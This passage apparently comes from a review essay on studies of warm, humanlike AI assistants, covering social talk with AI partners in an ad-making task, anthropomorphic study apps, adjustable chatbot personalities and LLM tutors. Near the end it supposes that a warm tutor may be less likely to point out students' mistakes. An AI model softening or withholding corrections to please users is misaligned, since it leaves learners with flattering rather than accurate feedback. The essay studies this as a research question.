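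In human pairs, more social talk was associated with more ads. A person who sent only social messages would be expected to submit 4.25 more ads than one who sent none. With an AI partner, the estimate was 4.80 ads lower, so that person would be expected to submit 0.55 fewer ads than one who sent none. Raters also judged the ads that more sociable people made with the AI to be worse.

Ju and Aral argue that rapport helps people coordinate with each other, but an AI needs no encouragement and takes no offence, so time spent building rapport with it has no benefit. This is plausible, but the loss in output is small. People working with the AI submitted an average of 5.8 ads each. The estimate implies that a person who raised the social share of their messages by ten percentage points would submit about 0.06 fewer ads.

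Even that small difference may not be due to the talk. The researchers randomly assigned partners but did not control how people spoke to them. Participants who were bored or stuck may have chatted more and also produced less. Those who mistook the AI for a human sent a larger share of social messages, but there were too few such participants to show whether the mistake hurt their performance.

Ju and Aral suggest telling some participants that their partner is an AI and not telling others. Another useful experiment would vary how chatty the AI is. If small talk wastes time, people working with a chattier AI should finish fewer ads of the same quality.

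### Ratings of warmer assistants

Much of the recent research on humanlike assistants measures only how people feel about them. *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students* (Tian and Qiu, 2026), for example, reports four experiments on study assistants with humanlike looks or language. In one, 118 students in Shenzhen saw the icon of a translation app, either plain or with a smiling face, a headset and a raised thumb. The humanlike versions made students feel more positive and more as if they were with someone, and these effects were stronger in lonelier students. This agrees with the three-factor theory's prediction about loneliness. The experiments measured emotions and not learning, though a student who feels cheerful about a translation app might practise more.

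In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with eight sliders as they talked to it about stress, a nightmare or a difficult team. Participants saw the adjustable chatbot as more humanlike and reported more trust in it. The researchers did not test how well participants handled the problems they discussed, so the sliders could have made the advice more pleasant but less useful without the study detecting it.

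Even ratings of usefulness are a poor substitute for measuring how well people work. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal increased its rated usefulness by 0.53 points out of 7, while raising its competence increased it by 3.02. People noticed when a chatbot was incompetent. Warmth may have raised ratings because friendly answers helped people understand the subject, or because people gave higher marks to a chatbot they liked.

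Some studies of LLM tutors do measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a 2026 synthesis of research through August of that year, concludes that LLM tutors can improve learning, but that fluent dialogue alone is not enough. The benefit depends partly on how students engage with the tutor, and on whether researchers measure immediate performance, lasting knowledge or the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

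A warm manner could affect these outcomes in opposite directions, by keeping a student practising for longer but making the tutor less likely to point out mistakes. Researchers could randomly assign students to a warm or a plain tutor that gave the same explanations and corrections, then test them without the tutor some weeks later. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 students in each group, more than 20 times the whole sample of the self-study experiment.
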